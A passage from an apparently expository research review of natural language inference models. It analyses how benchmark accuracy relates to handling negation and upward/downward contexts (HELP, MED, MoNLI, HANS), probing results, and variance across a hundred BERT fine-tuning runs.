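| SNLI | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.21 | +0.38 |
| MNLI | −0.62 | −0.81 | +0.26 | +0.14 |
| ANLI average | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

A negative coefficient means that higher accuracy goes with lower sensitivity, which is undesirable, or with fewer needless flips, which is desirable. On all three benchmarks, the more accurate models tend to be less sensitive to context and to make fewer needless flips when it changes. For word pairs, the coefficients are small, and the one for sensitivity changes sign between SNLI and MNLI.

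The strongest correlation in the table is −0.81, between accuracy and needless flips. The four models with about 94% on MNLI make few needless flips because they rarely react to the context at all. Judging robustness by needless flips alone would therefore make the more accurate models look more robust, the opposite of what Rozanova and colleagues conclude. If we instead rank the models by the gap between sensitivity and needless flips, which doesn't reward a model for ignoring the context, the correlation with MNLI accuracy is −0.64.

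### How much depends on which models are included

With eight unrelated models, chance alone would produce a coefficient beyond about ±0.74 one time in twenty. Only two of the twelve coefficients pass that threshold, and it is too low for these models because they are closely related. Three of the eight are copies of three others with extra training on HELP. That training made two of the copies much more sensitive to context and much less accurate on MNLI, which is enough to produce a negative correlation even if accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to context in general.

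Leaving out some of the models shows how unstable the coefficients for MNLI are.

| Models included | Context: sensitivity | Context: needless flips | Word pair: sensitivity | Word pair: needless flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | −0.62 | −0.81 | +0.26 | +0.14 |
| The five without HELP training | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| The six that are not BERT-base | −0.60 | −0.54 | −0.77 | +0.60 |
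| The four that are neither | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

Removing the two BERT models changes the coefficient for word-pair sensitivity from +0.26 to −0.77. Both rank at the bottom for accuracy and word-pair sensitivity, so including them hides a negative relation among the other six. That relation is again mostly due to HELP training, which raised word-pair sensitivity too.

The last row has a different problem, which is that the four remaining models have very similar MNLI scores, between 93.6% and 94.3%. A matched set has about 10,000 items, so each score has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, and another sample of items could easily put the four models in a different order. The correlation of +0.40 among them is therefore not evidence that accuracy predicted the results.

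So we can't infer from the coefficients how accuracy and robustness are related among fine-tuned models in general. But a higher MNLI score doesn't reliably mean a better response to context, since even this small group includes very large exceptions.

Rozanova and colleagues also conclude that models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it depends mainly on the results for the two BERT models, which there are good reasons to distrust. The four models at about 94% on MNLI behave rather alike, with context sensitivity between 8% and 18% and word-pair sensitivity between 61% and 68%. The clearest contrast is among the low scorers. The two BERT models and the two larger models with HELP training all score between 72.7% and 76.6% on SNLI, but the gap between sensitivity and needless flips on contexts is under 8 points for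 the BERT models and at least 60 for the other two.

### RoBERTa with and without ANLI training

The two RoBERTa-large models without HELP training give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and size. One was fine-tuned on MNLI alone and the other on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI.

| Measure | MNLI only | Four datasets | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI accuracy | 93.1% | 94.9% | +1.8 |
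| MNLI accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | −0.5 |
| ANLI round 1 accuracy | 61.4% | 81.0% | +19.6 |
| ANLI round 2 accuracy | 52.9% | 65.9% | +13.0 |
| ANLI round 3 accuracy | 53.3% | 66.6% | +13.4 |
| Context sensitivity | 8.1% | 9.3% | +1.2 |
| Needless context flips | 10.7% | 9.3% | −1.4 |
| Word-pair sensitivity | 61.3% | 68.2% | +6.9 |
| Needless word-pair flips | 34.3% | 29.4% | −4.9 |

A gain of almost 20 points on the first round of ANLI came with practically no gain in context sensitivity. The model still changes its answer equally often whether or not the new context alters the correct label. Training on ANLI did little for context sensitivity even though people wrote its items to expose weaknesses in models like this one, and Nie and colleagues found negation in 6% to 14% of the hypotheses in the development sets. Perhaps the labels of those items rarely depend on combining the negation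 with a more general or more specific term.

For word pairs, however, the gap between sensitivity and needless flips grew from 26.9 to 38.8 points while MNLI accuracy fell by half a point. ANLI accuracy rose with this apparent improvement. If we count each of the 400 seeds as a single observation, the rise in word-pair sensitivity is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

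InfoBERT, trained on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI, shows much the same pattern. Its word-pair rates are within a point of those of the RoBERTa model trained on four datasets. InfoBERT wasn't trained on FEVER, so FEVER is probably not what helped. Its context sensitivity is somewhat higher, at 17.6%, with 12.7% needless flips. That might come from its modified training objective, but the gap is small and one model is too little to go on.

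BART fine-tuned on MNLI scores 6 points higher than the first RoBERTa model on the third round of ANLI, but the two match almost exactly on MNLI and on both word-pair measures. BART's lead may come from how Nie and colleagues collected the ANLI items. In rounds 2 and 3 the annotators were trying to fool RoBERTa models, so the items are especially hard for RoBERTa.

### Training data and the predictive value of a score

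Among the five models without HELP training, the average ANLI score has a rank correlation of +0.8 with word-pair sensitivity and −0.9 with needless word-pair flips. Both correlations are strong and in the desirable direction, but they don't establish that ANLI accuracy predicts how well a model handles word pairs.

Two of those five models, though, were trained on ANLI. They have higher ANLI scores than the other three, as one would expect after training on the same kind of item, and they also handle word pairs better. Within each group, ANLI scores don't help predict word-pair sensitivity. Of the two trained on ANLI, InfoBERT has the higher average ANLI score but slightly lower word-pair sensitivity. Among the other three, BERT and BART have nearly the same average ANLI score (58.1% and 58.4%), but BERT's word-pair sensitivity is 35.0% and BART's is 61.8%.

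It isn't certain that ANLI caused the improvement, because both models also trained on SNLI, which the RoBERTa and BART models fine-tuned on MNLI did not. Testing a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI without ANLI would settle this. Nie and colleagues trained such a model and found that adding ANLI data clearly improved accuracy on ANLI itself. They also compared training sets of equal size. Replacing part of the SNLI and MNLI data with ANLI data raised three-label accuracy on the round 1 development set from 45.1% to 72.6%, while matched MNLI accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.3%. Rozanova and colleagues did not run their swaps on a model trained without ANLI in this way, so there is no equivalent result for word pairs.

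To test whether a score has predictive value of its own, one should train several models on the same data and compare their scores with their performance on something else. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) compared six models, from simple recurrent networks to BERT-base, in this way across other benchmarks. When all six were trained on MNLI, they ranked in the same order by MNLI accuracy as by SNLI accuracy.

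| Model, trained on MNLI | MNLI | SNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 73.1% | 63.8% | 54.1% |
| HBMP | 73.2% | 65.3% | 54.1% |
| ESIM | 76.8% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| KIM | 77.3% | 68.5% | 50.9% |
| ESIM + ELMo | 80.2% | 69.1% | 51.4% |
| BERT-base | 84.0% | 80.4% | 55.0% |

On SICK, the models' order had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with their order on MNLI. SICK's sentence pairs came from an automatic procedure and cover logical features such as negation, conjunction and relative clauses, whereas people wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI under nearly the same instructions. So with training data held fixed, MNLI accuracy correctly predicted how these models ranked on a similar benchmark, but barely predicted how they ranked on a dissimilar one. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only six models and didn't test changes of context or word pair, but their design avoids the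 confounding of training data and score that affects the eight models here.

### Scores below the constant answer

Several of the benchmark scores are so low that ranking models by them makes little sense. On MNLI, always giving the same answer would score roughly two thirds. The two BERT models score lower than that, at 62.0% and 62.7%, and RoBERTa with HELP training scores about the same, at 66.8%.

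Nie and colleagues report that 334 of the 1,000 ANLI test items in each of rounds 1 and 2 are entailments, as are 402 of the 1,200 in round 3. Always answering "not entailment" therefore scores 66.6%, 66.6% and 66.5%. Six of the eight models score below this in every round. The two with ANLI training score well above it in round 1, but they score 68.2% and 65.9% in round 2, and 68.3% and 66.6% in round 3. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so none of those four scores is distinguishable from the score from always answering "not entailment".

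The models may still have learned something about the harder rounds from ANLI training. The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on the same four datasets scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3 with all three labels, where a constant answer gets only a third. Merging the three labels into two raises the constant answer's score by 33 points and erases most of the model's advantage over it. For a model that answers "entailment" about a third of the time, random guessing at the same rate is a fairer comparison, and it gets 56% on two labels.

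The low scores matter more for the correlations, because the six models without ANLI training average between 51.8% and 58.4% on ANLI, close to random guessing, and differences of a few tenths of a point decide some of their ranks. For example, BERT with HELP training ranks above BART with HELP training by 52.0% to 51.8%. Most of the ranking behind the ANLI coefficients is therefore noise or reflects which model the annotators were trying to fool. The coefficients of −0.05 and +0.12 for word pairs should not count as evidence that ANLI accuracy is unrelated to the response to word pairs.

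### The label-order warning and BERT

The preprint by Rozanova and colleagues included a sensible warning about label order, which they left out of the 2024 version. On Hugging Face, the site where researchers share trained models, a user reported a mismatch in RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI in the thread *id2label and label2id are incompatible with multi_nli dataset*. The dataset uses 0 for entailment and 2 for contradiction, and the model reverses them. A reply explains that this is not an error, because the model learned the labels in that order. Another popular model, Hugging Face's *nli deberta v3 large*, uses a third order: contradiction, entailment, neutral.

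Such mistakes do happen. A Hugging Face page for a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI lists its three-label accuracy on MNLI's mismatched set as 7% before somebody corrected the label order and 84.44% afterwards.

The four models that scored about 94% on MNLI did not have a swapped entailment label, since a swap would have left them with only about a third of the items right.

BERT's SNLI score is also too high for a simple swap, but too low for a normal BERT-base model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI and got 90.4% on SNLI and 75.5% on MNLI with three labels. Rozanova and colleagues' two-class scores of 76.6% and 62.0% are therefore each at least 13 points lower than they should be. The shortfall is about the same on both benchmarks, so a fault in one of the datasets is unlikely.

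BERT's results after training on HELP also look odd. In the paper that introduced NLI-XY, Rozanova and colleagues tested the models on held-out HELP items. After the training, RoBERTa got 97.6% of them right and BART 89.0%, but BERT got only 66.8%, up from 63.6% before. BERT's accuracy on NLI-XY fell from 49.1% to 44.8%, below the 59.5% that always answering "non-entailment" would get. BERT-base's smaller size hardly explains why it learned so little from the training set.

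No source establishes what went wrong. Rozanova and colleagues call the model "bert-base-uncased-snli". Hugging Face hosts a public model of that name, but its page has no model card, and they don't say whether it is the one they used. If the label order played some part, it would also affect the flip rates, because scoring that read "contradiction" as "entailment" would count a move from neutral to contradiction as a change when it should not. Rerunning the BERT model on SNLI with each possible label order would take minutes and would show whether its two rows belong in any comparison.

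## Training on negation and quantifiers with the HELP dataset

Adding SNLI, FEVER and ANLI to RoBERTa's training barely changed its response to context, but further training on HELP changed it a great deal. HELP has less than a tenth as many items as MNLI, so the kind of item probably explains the difference, rather than the amount of data.

### Why ordinary training data teach so little

MNLI's training set has about 392,000 sentence pairs. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) found only 77 downward inferences among them, or about one in 5,000. One infers "No horse racing is allowed on the Range" from "No racin' on the Range". "No" or "never" occurs in both sentences of 1,700 pairs, but most of these are not downward inferences.

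Yanaka and colleagues suspect that people seldom draw such inferences because they sound odd in conversation. Someone who has no cat has no three-legged cat either, but few annotators would write this when asked for a sentence that must be true. Leaving out a detail or choosing a vaguer word is more natural, as in changing "dogs in a field" to "animals outdoors". A model that treats every more general hypothesis as entailed will therefore seldom be wrong during training.

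SNLI is no better. Geiger and colleagues found only 38 pairs in it with negation in both sentences. They also trained models on SNLI and MNLI together, but the results on negated test items stayed almost the same, even though they counted about 18,000 such pairs in MNLI. Training on many examples of "not" helps little if the label rarely depends on how "not" reverses the direction of the inference.

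### Three datasets on upward and downward contexts

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *HELP*, wrote a program to generate such items in large numbers. It works in four steps:

1. Take a sentence with a word such as "every", "no", "without" or "if" from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts with annotated grammar and word senses.
2. Use the grammar to find the phrases that this word affects, and work out whether each position is upward or downward. One negative word inside the scope of another can reverse the direction again.
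3. Replace a term with a more general or more specific one from the lexical database WordNet, or delete a modifier or an "and" or "or" phrase. The direction of the context then determines the label.
4. Swap the premise and the hypothesis to get a second item.

HELP has about 36,000 items, including 21,192 with downward contexts and 7,784 with upward ones. Every item is labeled entailment or neutral, so there are no contradictions. Yanaka and colleagues checked 500 items by hand and judged 146 unnatural. For example, WordNet lists "happening" as a more general term for "experience", so the program produced the premise "You have no driving happening". They kept such items because they wanted HELP for training, not testing.

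MED is the matching test set, and people wrote most of it. Yanaka and colleagues underlined a phrase in each sentence and asked crowd workers to make it more specific, which gave 15,339 hypotheses. Three workers then judged whether each hypothesis followed from the original sentence and whether both sentences made sense. Yanaka and colleagues kept the 3,354 pairs on which all three agreed with the logically correct label. Swapping premise and hypothesis in some of these gave 4,068 items, and another 1,314 came from linguistics publications and older test sets. MED has 3,270 downward items, 1,820 upward ones and 292 that are neither. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 50.4%.

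Because MED's items were strictly selected, unclear items are unlikely to explain a model's failures on it. But most of MED comes from the same text collection as HELP, so a model trained on HELP has the advantage of familiar style and subject matter. On the downward items from linguistics publications and older test sets, BERT trained on MNLI got 33.8% right and BERT trained on MNLI and HELP got 69.5%, so the improvement is not confined to sentences from the shared source.

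MoNLI tests the same ability in a narrower form. Geiger and colleagues replaced one noun in sentences from SNLI with a more general or more specific one, as in "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers". In 1,202 of the 2,678 items, the noun is in the scope of "not", and in the other 1,476 nothing reverses the direction of entailment. Half of the items are entailments. All the replacement nouns occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a model's errors.

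BERT trained on SNLI correctly answered 94.4% of the items without negation and 2.2% of the items with negation. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT almost always gave the answer that would have been correct without "not".

Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on 1,002 of the negated items. It got 90.0% of the other 200 right, even though the nouns tested in those items had not appeared in the negated training items. BERT can therefore learn what "not" does, and its first result reflects what was missing from SNLI.

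### Gains and losses on MED and MoNLI

In the paper that introduced NLI-XY, Rozanova and colleagues report that training on HELP raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MED from 46.1% to 78.2% and BART's from 46.5% to 77.2%, but lowered BERT's from 49.4% to 46.1%. Before the training, RoBERTa and BART both scored below the baseline of always giving the same answer.

Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, trained the same kind of RoBERTa model on HELP and separated its scores by context direction.

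| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | Before HELP | After HELP |
|---|---|---|
| MoNLI, upward | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| MoNLI, downward | 5.3% | 98.7% |
| MED, upward | 82.1% | 64.5% |
| MED, downward | 25.8% | 86.3% |

On MoNLI, where "not" is the only word that creates a downward context, RoBERTa improved on the downward items without getting worse on the upward ones. On MED, which has a much wider variety of contexts, it lost almost 18 points on the upward items. It seems to have learned the effect of "not" well but to treat too many other contexts as downward.

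Yanaka and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT. MED has 240 items in which two reversals cancel out, so the context is upward. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". Adding HELP to the training data reduced BERT's accuracy on these items from 74.2% to 28.7%. BERT may have learned to reverse its answer when a sentence contains a word like "every" or "not", without accounting for how two such words cancel out.

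The balance of upward and downward items in the training set also matters. Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 HELP items, varying this balance, and it did better on downward than on upward items once more than half of the training items were downward. In the full HELP dataset, nearly three quarters of the upward and downward items are downward.

The fall in BERT's MED score adds to the doubts about that model. In the 2021 study, a model of the same name started from the same 49.4% and rose to 60.2% after HELP training. Its accuracy on SNLI, the dataset it was fine-tuned on, is 40.8% in that study but 76.6% in the eight-model study. Misread labels could produce a score as low as the first. The BERT model that Yanaka and colleagues trained on MNLI and HELP together reached 71.6% on MED, so the architecture can evidently learn from HELP.

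### Error maps and probes

Rozanova and colleagues drew separate error maps of NLI-XY for entailments in upward contexts and entailments in downward contexts, with word pairs as rows and contexts as columns. The models trained on MNLI did well on the entailments in upward contexts but were systematically wrong on those in downward contexts, as one would expect if they treat every context as upward.

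The maps don't show whether a model fails to detect the direction of the context or detects it but doesn't use it, so Rozanova and colleagues used probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input, while the model stays fixed. They took the final-layer vectors for the two terms of each item and trained one set of probes to predict whether the context was upward or downward, and another to predict how the terms were related.

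A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. Rozanova and colleagues therefore added a control task, in which they gave each context a random label and used that label wherever the context occurred. A probe that does well on the control task must be memorising, since the labels are random. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They trained 20 probes of varying complexity for each task and reported the accuracy of the most selective one.

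| Model | Context direction: before HELP | After HELP | Word relation: before HELP | After HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 59% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| BART, MNLI | 70% | 73% | 64% | 70% |
| BERT, SNLI | 73% | 73% | 51% | 51% |

Always giving the most common answer would score about 51% for context direction and 40% for word relation. RoBERTa's results are consistent with a simple explanation in which context direction was barely readable before HELP training, became readable with training, and then improved the model's answers.

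BART does not fit this account. After training on HELP, its accuracy on MED rose by 31 points, while the probe's accuracy rose by only 3. The probe was already 70% accurate before that training, so BART's vectors already contained much of the information. But BART had hardly used it, since it changed its answer on only 13% of the relevant context swaps. Training on HELP seems mainly to have made BART use this information. Alternatively, the change may have happened outside the vectors the probe tested, because BART's classifier reads the decoder's state at the last position, not the vectors for the two terms.

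BERT has the highest probe accuracy for context before HELP training but still fails on MED. This also suggests that information can be present without being used, but the evidence is less clear than for BART. A model needs both the context and the relation between the terms to answer correctly, and the relation was hard to read from BERT's vectors. BERT's score on MED may also be wrong if Rozanova and colleagues misread its labels, which would not affect the probe.

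After HELP training, the accuracy of the probe for word relations on RoBERTa fell from 84% to 76%, even though the model's response to changes of word pair improved. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract information, which need not match how much the model uses it.

Geiger and colleagues tested reliance more directly by changing the information and observing the answer. They gave one item to the BERT model they had trained on negated MoNLI items and, partway through its computation, replaced the vector for the hypothesis noun with the corresponding vector from a different item. If that vector encodes the relation between the two nouns, and the model uses it, the answer should reverse exactly when the two items have opposite relations.

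Geiger and colleagues made about seven million such replacements, one for every pair of items, at the most promising of 36 locations. The answers matched the prediction throughout four groups of items, the largest with 98 members. Chance would produce almost no groups larger than 20. The model therefore uses the relation between the nouns in this way for some items, but even the largest group is a small part of the 2,678 items. The researchers note that their search could have missed larger groups or other locations.

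### The loss of benchmark accuracy

Training on HELP made RoBERTa and BART much less accurate on the benchmarks in the eight-model study, but the losses in other experiments with HELP were quite different.

| Study | Model and training | MNLI before | MNLI after | SNLI before | SNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yanaka and colleagues, 2019 | BERT, MNLI and HELP together | 84.6% | 84.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
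| Rozanova and colleagues, 2021 | RoBERTa, MNLI, then HELP | 94.1% | 82.7% | 93.1% | 74.4% |
| Rozanova and colleagues, 2021 | RoBERTa, MNLI, then contexts, then HELP | 94.1% | 81.0% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Rozanova and colleagues, 2024 | RoBERTa, MNLI, then HELP | 94.1% | 66.8% | 93.1% | 73.8% |
| Rozanova and colleagues, 2024 | BART, MNLI, then HELP | 94.0% | 80.2% | 93.5% | 72.7% |

The BERT scores use three labels and the others use two. The "before" figure for BERT comes from a separate model trained on MNLI alone.

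RoBERTa's MNLI score after HELP training differs by 16 points between the 2021 and 2024 studies, although its SNLI scores differ by less than one. If the two trained models were very different, their SNLI scores would probably differ more too, so the discrepancy may come from how Rozanova and colleagues evaluated MNLI. Their 66.8% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. Even the smaller of the two MNLI losses, 11 points, is large.

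Rozanova and colleagues suggest that any training that discourages shortcuts may lower benchmark scores. If shortcuts help on MNLI, a model that stops using them will mislabel some items that it used to get right. This could explain part of the drop in accuracy, but not a drop to the score of a model that always gives the same answer. A model that had replaced its shortcuts with sound reasoning would still label most MNLI items correctly, as people do.

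Forgetting is a more likely cause. A network trained further on new data can lose abilities that the new data don't exercise, and HELP items look very little like MNLI items. Yanaka and colleagues avoided this by mixing the two datasets. BERT's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on matched MNLI and 0.3 on mismatched MNLI, and in their MED paper the same mixture raised its MED score from 44.7% to 71.6%. They describe MNLI as a "buffer" against HELP's side effects. A model can evidently learn about downward contexts without losing much accuracy on MNLI. But BERT may still have used shortcuts on MNLI-like items after the mixed training, so the result doesn't rule out that shortcuts partly caused the other losses.

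Training in sequence does not always greatly reduce accuracy on the first dataset either. Further training on MoNLI lowered BERT's SNLI accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.5%. But Geiger and colleagues chose the amount of training that gave the best average on the two tests, and ESIM, an older network without BERT's pre-training, still fell from 87.9% to 56.9% on SNLI.

HELP's labels may also contribute. Its items contain no contradictions, and the premise and hypothesis usually differ in only one phrase. A model trained on it isn't trained to recognise contradictions, and may start to label them as entailments. HELP's many downward items could also train a model to label more specific hypotheses as entailments. The model may then do the same with MNLI's neutral hypotheses, which often add a detail to the premise. Sorting the new errors on MNLI by their original label could separate these causes,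 but Rozanova and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

In their 2021 study, Rozanova and colleagues added a stage of training. They replaced one term in each HELP item with "x" and trained RoBERTa to classify the resulting context as upward or downward. For instance, "Every x laughed" is downward. RoBERTa achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 97.6% on contexts it had not seen. The researchers then trained it on HELP as before.

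The extra stage made little difference on MED, where accuracy was 76.4% with it and 77.4% without it. But the model with the extra stage scored 8 points higher on SNLI and about 2 points lower on MNLI. If benchmark losses measured the shortcuts a model stopped using, two models with similar accuracy on MED should have lost about the same amount. The size of the loss seems to depend more on the details of training, though some of the difference may be chance, since there was only one run of each model.

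### Negation in the models of 2026

All of these experiments used models fine-tuned for NLI. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave seven general-purpose language models simple negation problems without further training. Each problem had one or three statements and a claim, and the model had to choose between "must be true", "must be false" and "cannot be determined". For example, if John did not visit PlaceA, the claim that he visited PlaceA must be false, but whether he visited PlaceB cannot be determined.

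In the first of three tests, the statement and the claim described the same event, and either could be negated. In the second, they described different events, so the right answer was always "cannot be determined". In the third, the model had to find the one relevant statement among three.

| Model | Same event | Events don't match | Three statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
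| Phi-4 Mini Instruct | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Three models scored above 85% on every test, and the other four scored below 60% when the events did not match. OLMo and Granite handled negation well but made most of their errors by not recognising that a statement was irrelevant. Gemma 2 and Llama answered "must be true" to nearly everything, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they handle negation. All seven models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

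The results were weaker on more natural sentences. Doan and colleagues used 155 groups of MNLI items. Each group had four versions of an item, with a negation in the premise, the hypothesis, both or neither. Qwen got 80.2% of the items right and all four versions right in 54.8% of the groups. Phi's figures were 54.8% and 18.1%.

Doan and colleagues also intervened on the internal vectors of Qwen and Phi, much as Geiger and colleagues had done with BERT. They found a component that tracks whether the statement and the claim agree in being positive or negative. When the events matched, replacing that component with one of the opposite value reversed the answer in more than 99% of cases. These two models therefore encode this information and use it, at least for simple sentences.

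These tests cover negation but not quantifiers. Doan and colleagues point out that their account gives the wrong answer for "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" because it treats the two as different events. The tests also never replace a term with a more general or more specific one, so a model could pass them all and still make the mistake that RoBERTa makes on MoNLI.

Recognising which words a negation affects is still difficult for some small models. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B ten worked examples and asked it to identify the affected part of a sentence. It succeeded on 76.0% of sentences when it had to copy out that part, but on only 32.6% when it had to give just its last word, so some of the errors must come from the answer format rather than the negation. Yanaka and Yamamoto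 leave upward and downward contexts to future work.

Larger commercial models also make mistakes with negation, though on a different task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they repeated that answer, such as "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. These rates probably overstate how often negation causes errors in ordinary use, because people rarely ask such questions and a model might treat "not" as a mistake.

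Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues therefore devised a training method that penalizes an answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. This method reduced repetition and preserved more of the models' general ability than standard fine-tuning did.

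## One hundred BERT models with the same MNLI score

Most of the experiments described so far tested one trained copy of each model. But two fine-tuning runs with the same code and data produce different models, because the new output layer starts from random weights and the training items arrive in random order. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how different by fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI a hundred times and testing every copy on HANS, a challenge set about sentence structure.

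### HANS and its three shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and they distinguished three versions of this shortcut.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Example where it fails (premise / hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor |
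| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept |

All three shortcuts usually work on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 items where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the right label and 261 where it gives the wrong one. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence shortcut, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent shortcut. Of the 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to label those pairs as contradictions and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

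HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 items each. For each shortcut, five templates produce items that the shortcut gets right and five produce items that it gets wrong. Half of the items are therefore entailments, and a model that always follows the shortcuts scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so HANS avoids the odd sentences of NLI-XY. HANS has two labels, and "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment".

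### The hundred copies

All hundred copies started from the same pre-trained weights and made three passes over MNLI. Their accuracy on the 9,815 items of the matched development set ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of these items. All hundred were right on the same 6,526 items and wrong on the same 526.

The copies averaged at least 96% accuracy in 14 of the 15 HANS categories where the correct answer is "entailment". The table below covers 14 of the 15 categories where the correct answer is "non-entailment" and the shortcuts fail.

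| Shortcut | Category, with premise / hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject-object swap: The senators mentioned the artist / The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Lexical overlap | Prepositional phrase: The judge behind the manager saw the doctors / The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
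| Lexical overlap | Relative clause: The actors called the banker who the tourists saw / The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Lexical overlap | Conjunction: The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists / The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Lexical overlap | Passive: The senators were helped by the managers / The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
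| Subsequence | Clause after a verb: The managers heard the secretary resigned / The managers heard the secretary | 0% | 5% | 2% | 1 |
| Subsequence | Prepositional phrase on the subject: The managers near the scientist shouted / The scientist shouted | 0% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| Subsequence | Relative clause on the subject: The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor / The senator saw the actor | 0% | 23% | 7% | 4 |
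| Subsequence | Participle that looks like the main verb: The senators paid in the office danced / The senators paid in the office | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| Subsequence | Noun that looks like an object: Before the actors presented the doctors arrived / The actors presented the doctors | 2% | 13% | 6% | 2 |
| Constituent | Inside an "if" or "unless" clause: Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor / The senators ran | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
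| Constituent | Outside such a clause: Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned / The doctors resigned | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |
| Constituent | Clause after "said" and similar verbs: The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker / The lawyer saw the banker | 2% | 42% | 17% | 8 |
| Constituent | "Or": The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author / The athletes saw the author | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |

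Subject-object swap items only require a model to tell the subject of a verb from its object. The worst copy got none of these items right and the best got 66%, although the two were at most 1.2 points apart on MNLI.

In five of the categories, no copy got more than 5% right. Passives are the clearest case. Every copy answered "entailment" to nearly every passive, whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. The copies therefore got 99% to 100% right when it did follow, as with "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". A failure that recurs in all hundred runs probably comes from something the runs share, such as BERT's design, its pre-trained weights or MNLI.

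### What a range of one point can tell

The experiment can't show that MNLI accuracy is unrelated to performance on HANS, because MNLI accuracy hardly varied. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT-base ten times and got a standard deviation of 0.24 points on MNLI. Even if each extra point on MNLI brought ten extra points on subject-object swaps, which would be a strong relation, differences in MNLI accuracy would produce a standard deviation of only 2.4 points on the swaps. The standard deviation in the table is 17 points, so the correlation would be only 2.4/17, or about 0.14.

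The MNLI scores are also too imprecise to rank the copies. If two copies disagree on 6.9% of 9,815 items, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.27 points, which is about the size of a typical gap between two copies. So even if accuracy predicts robustness, MNLI scores are no use for choosing between models whose scores are this close.

Testing one copy of a model is also not enough to judge its architecture. In the original HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues tested a single BERT-base model, which got 0% on subject-object swaps. The later copies averaged 19%, so the first result could easily have misled a reader into concluding that BERT never learns from MNLI to tell subjects from objects. With a standard deviation of 17 points, comparing two architectures would take about 23 runs of each for a ten-point difference between their averages to be twice its standard error.

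This affects any study with one copy per model, including the eight-model study of changes of context and word pair. In that study, small differences between RoBERTa and BART could be due to chance, but the gains of more than 65 points in both after HELP training probably are not. A single run can't show how much results vary by chance. One copy would have been enough to discover the failure on passives, but not to show that results for passives are stable across copies while results for swaps are not.

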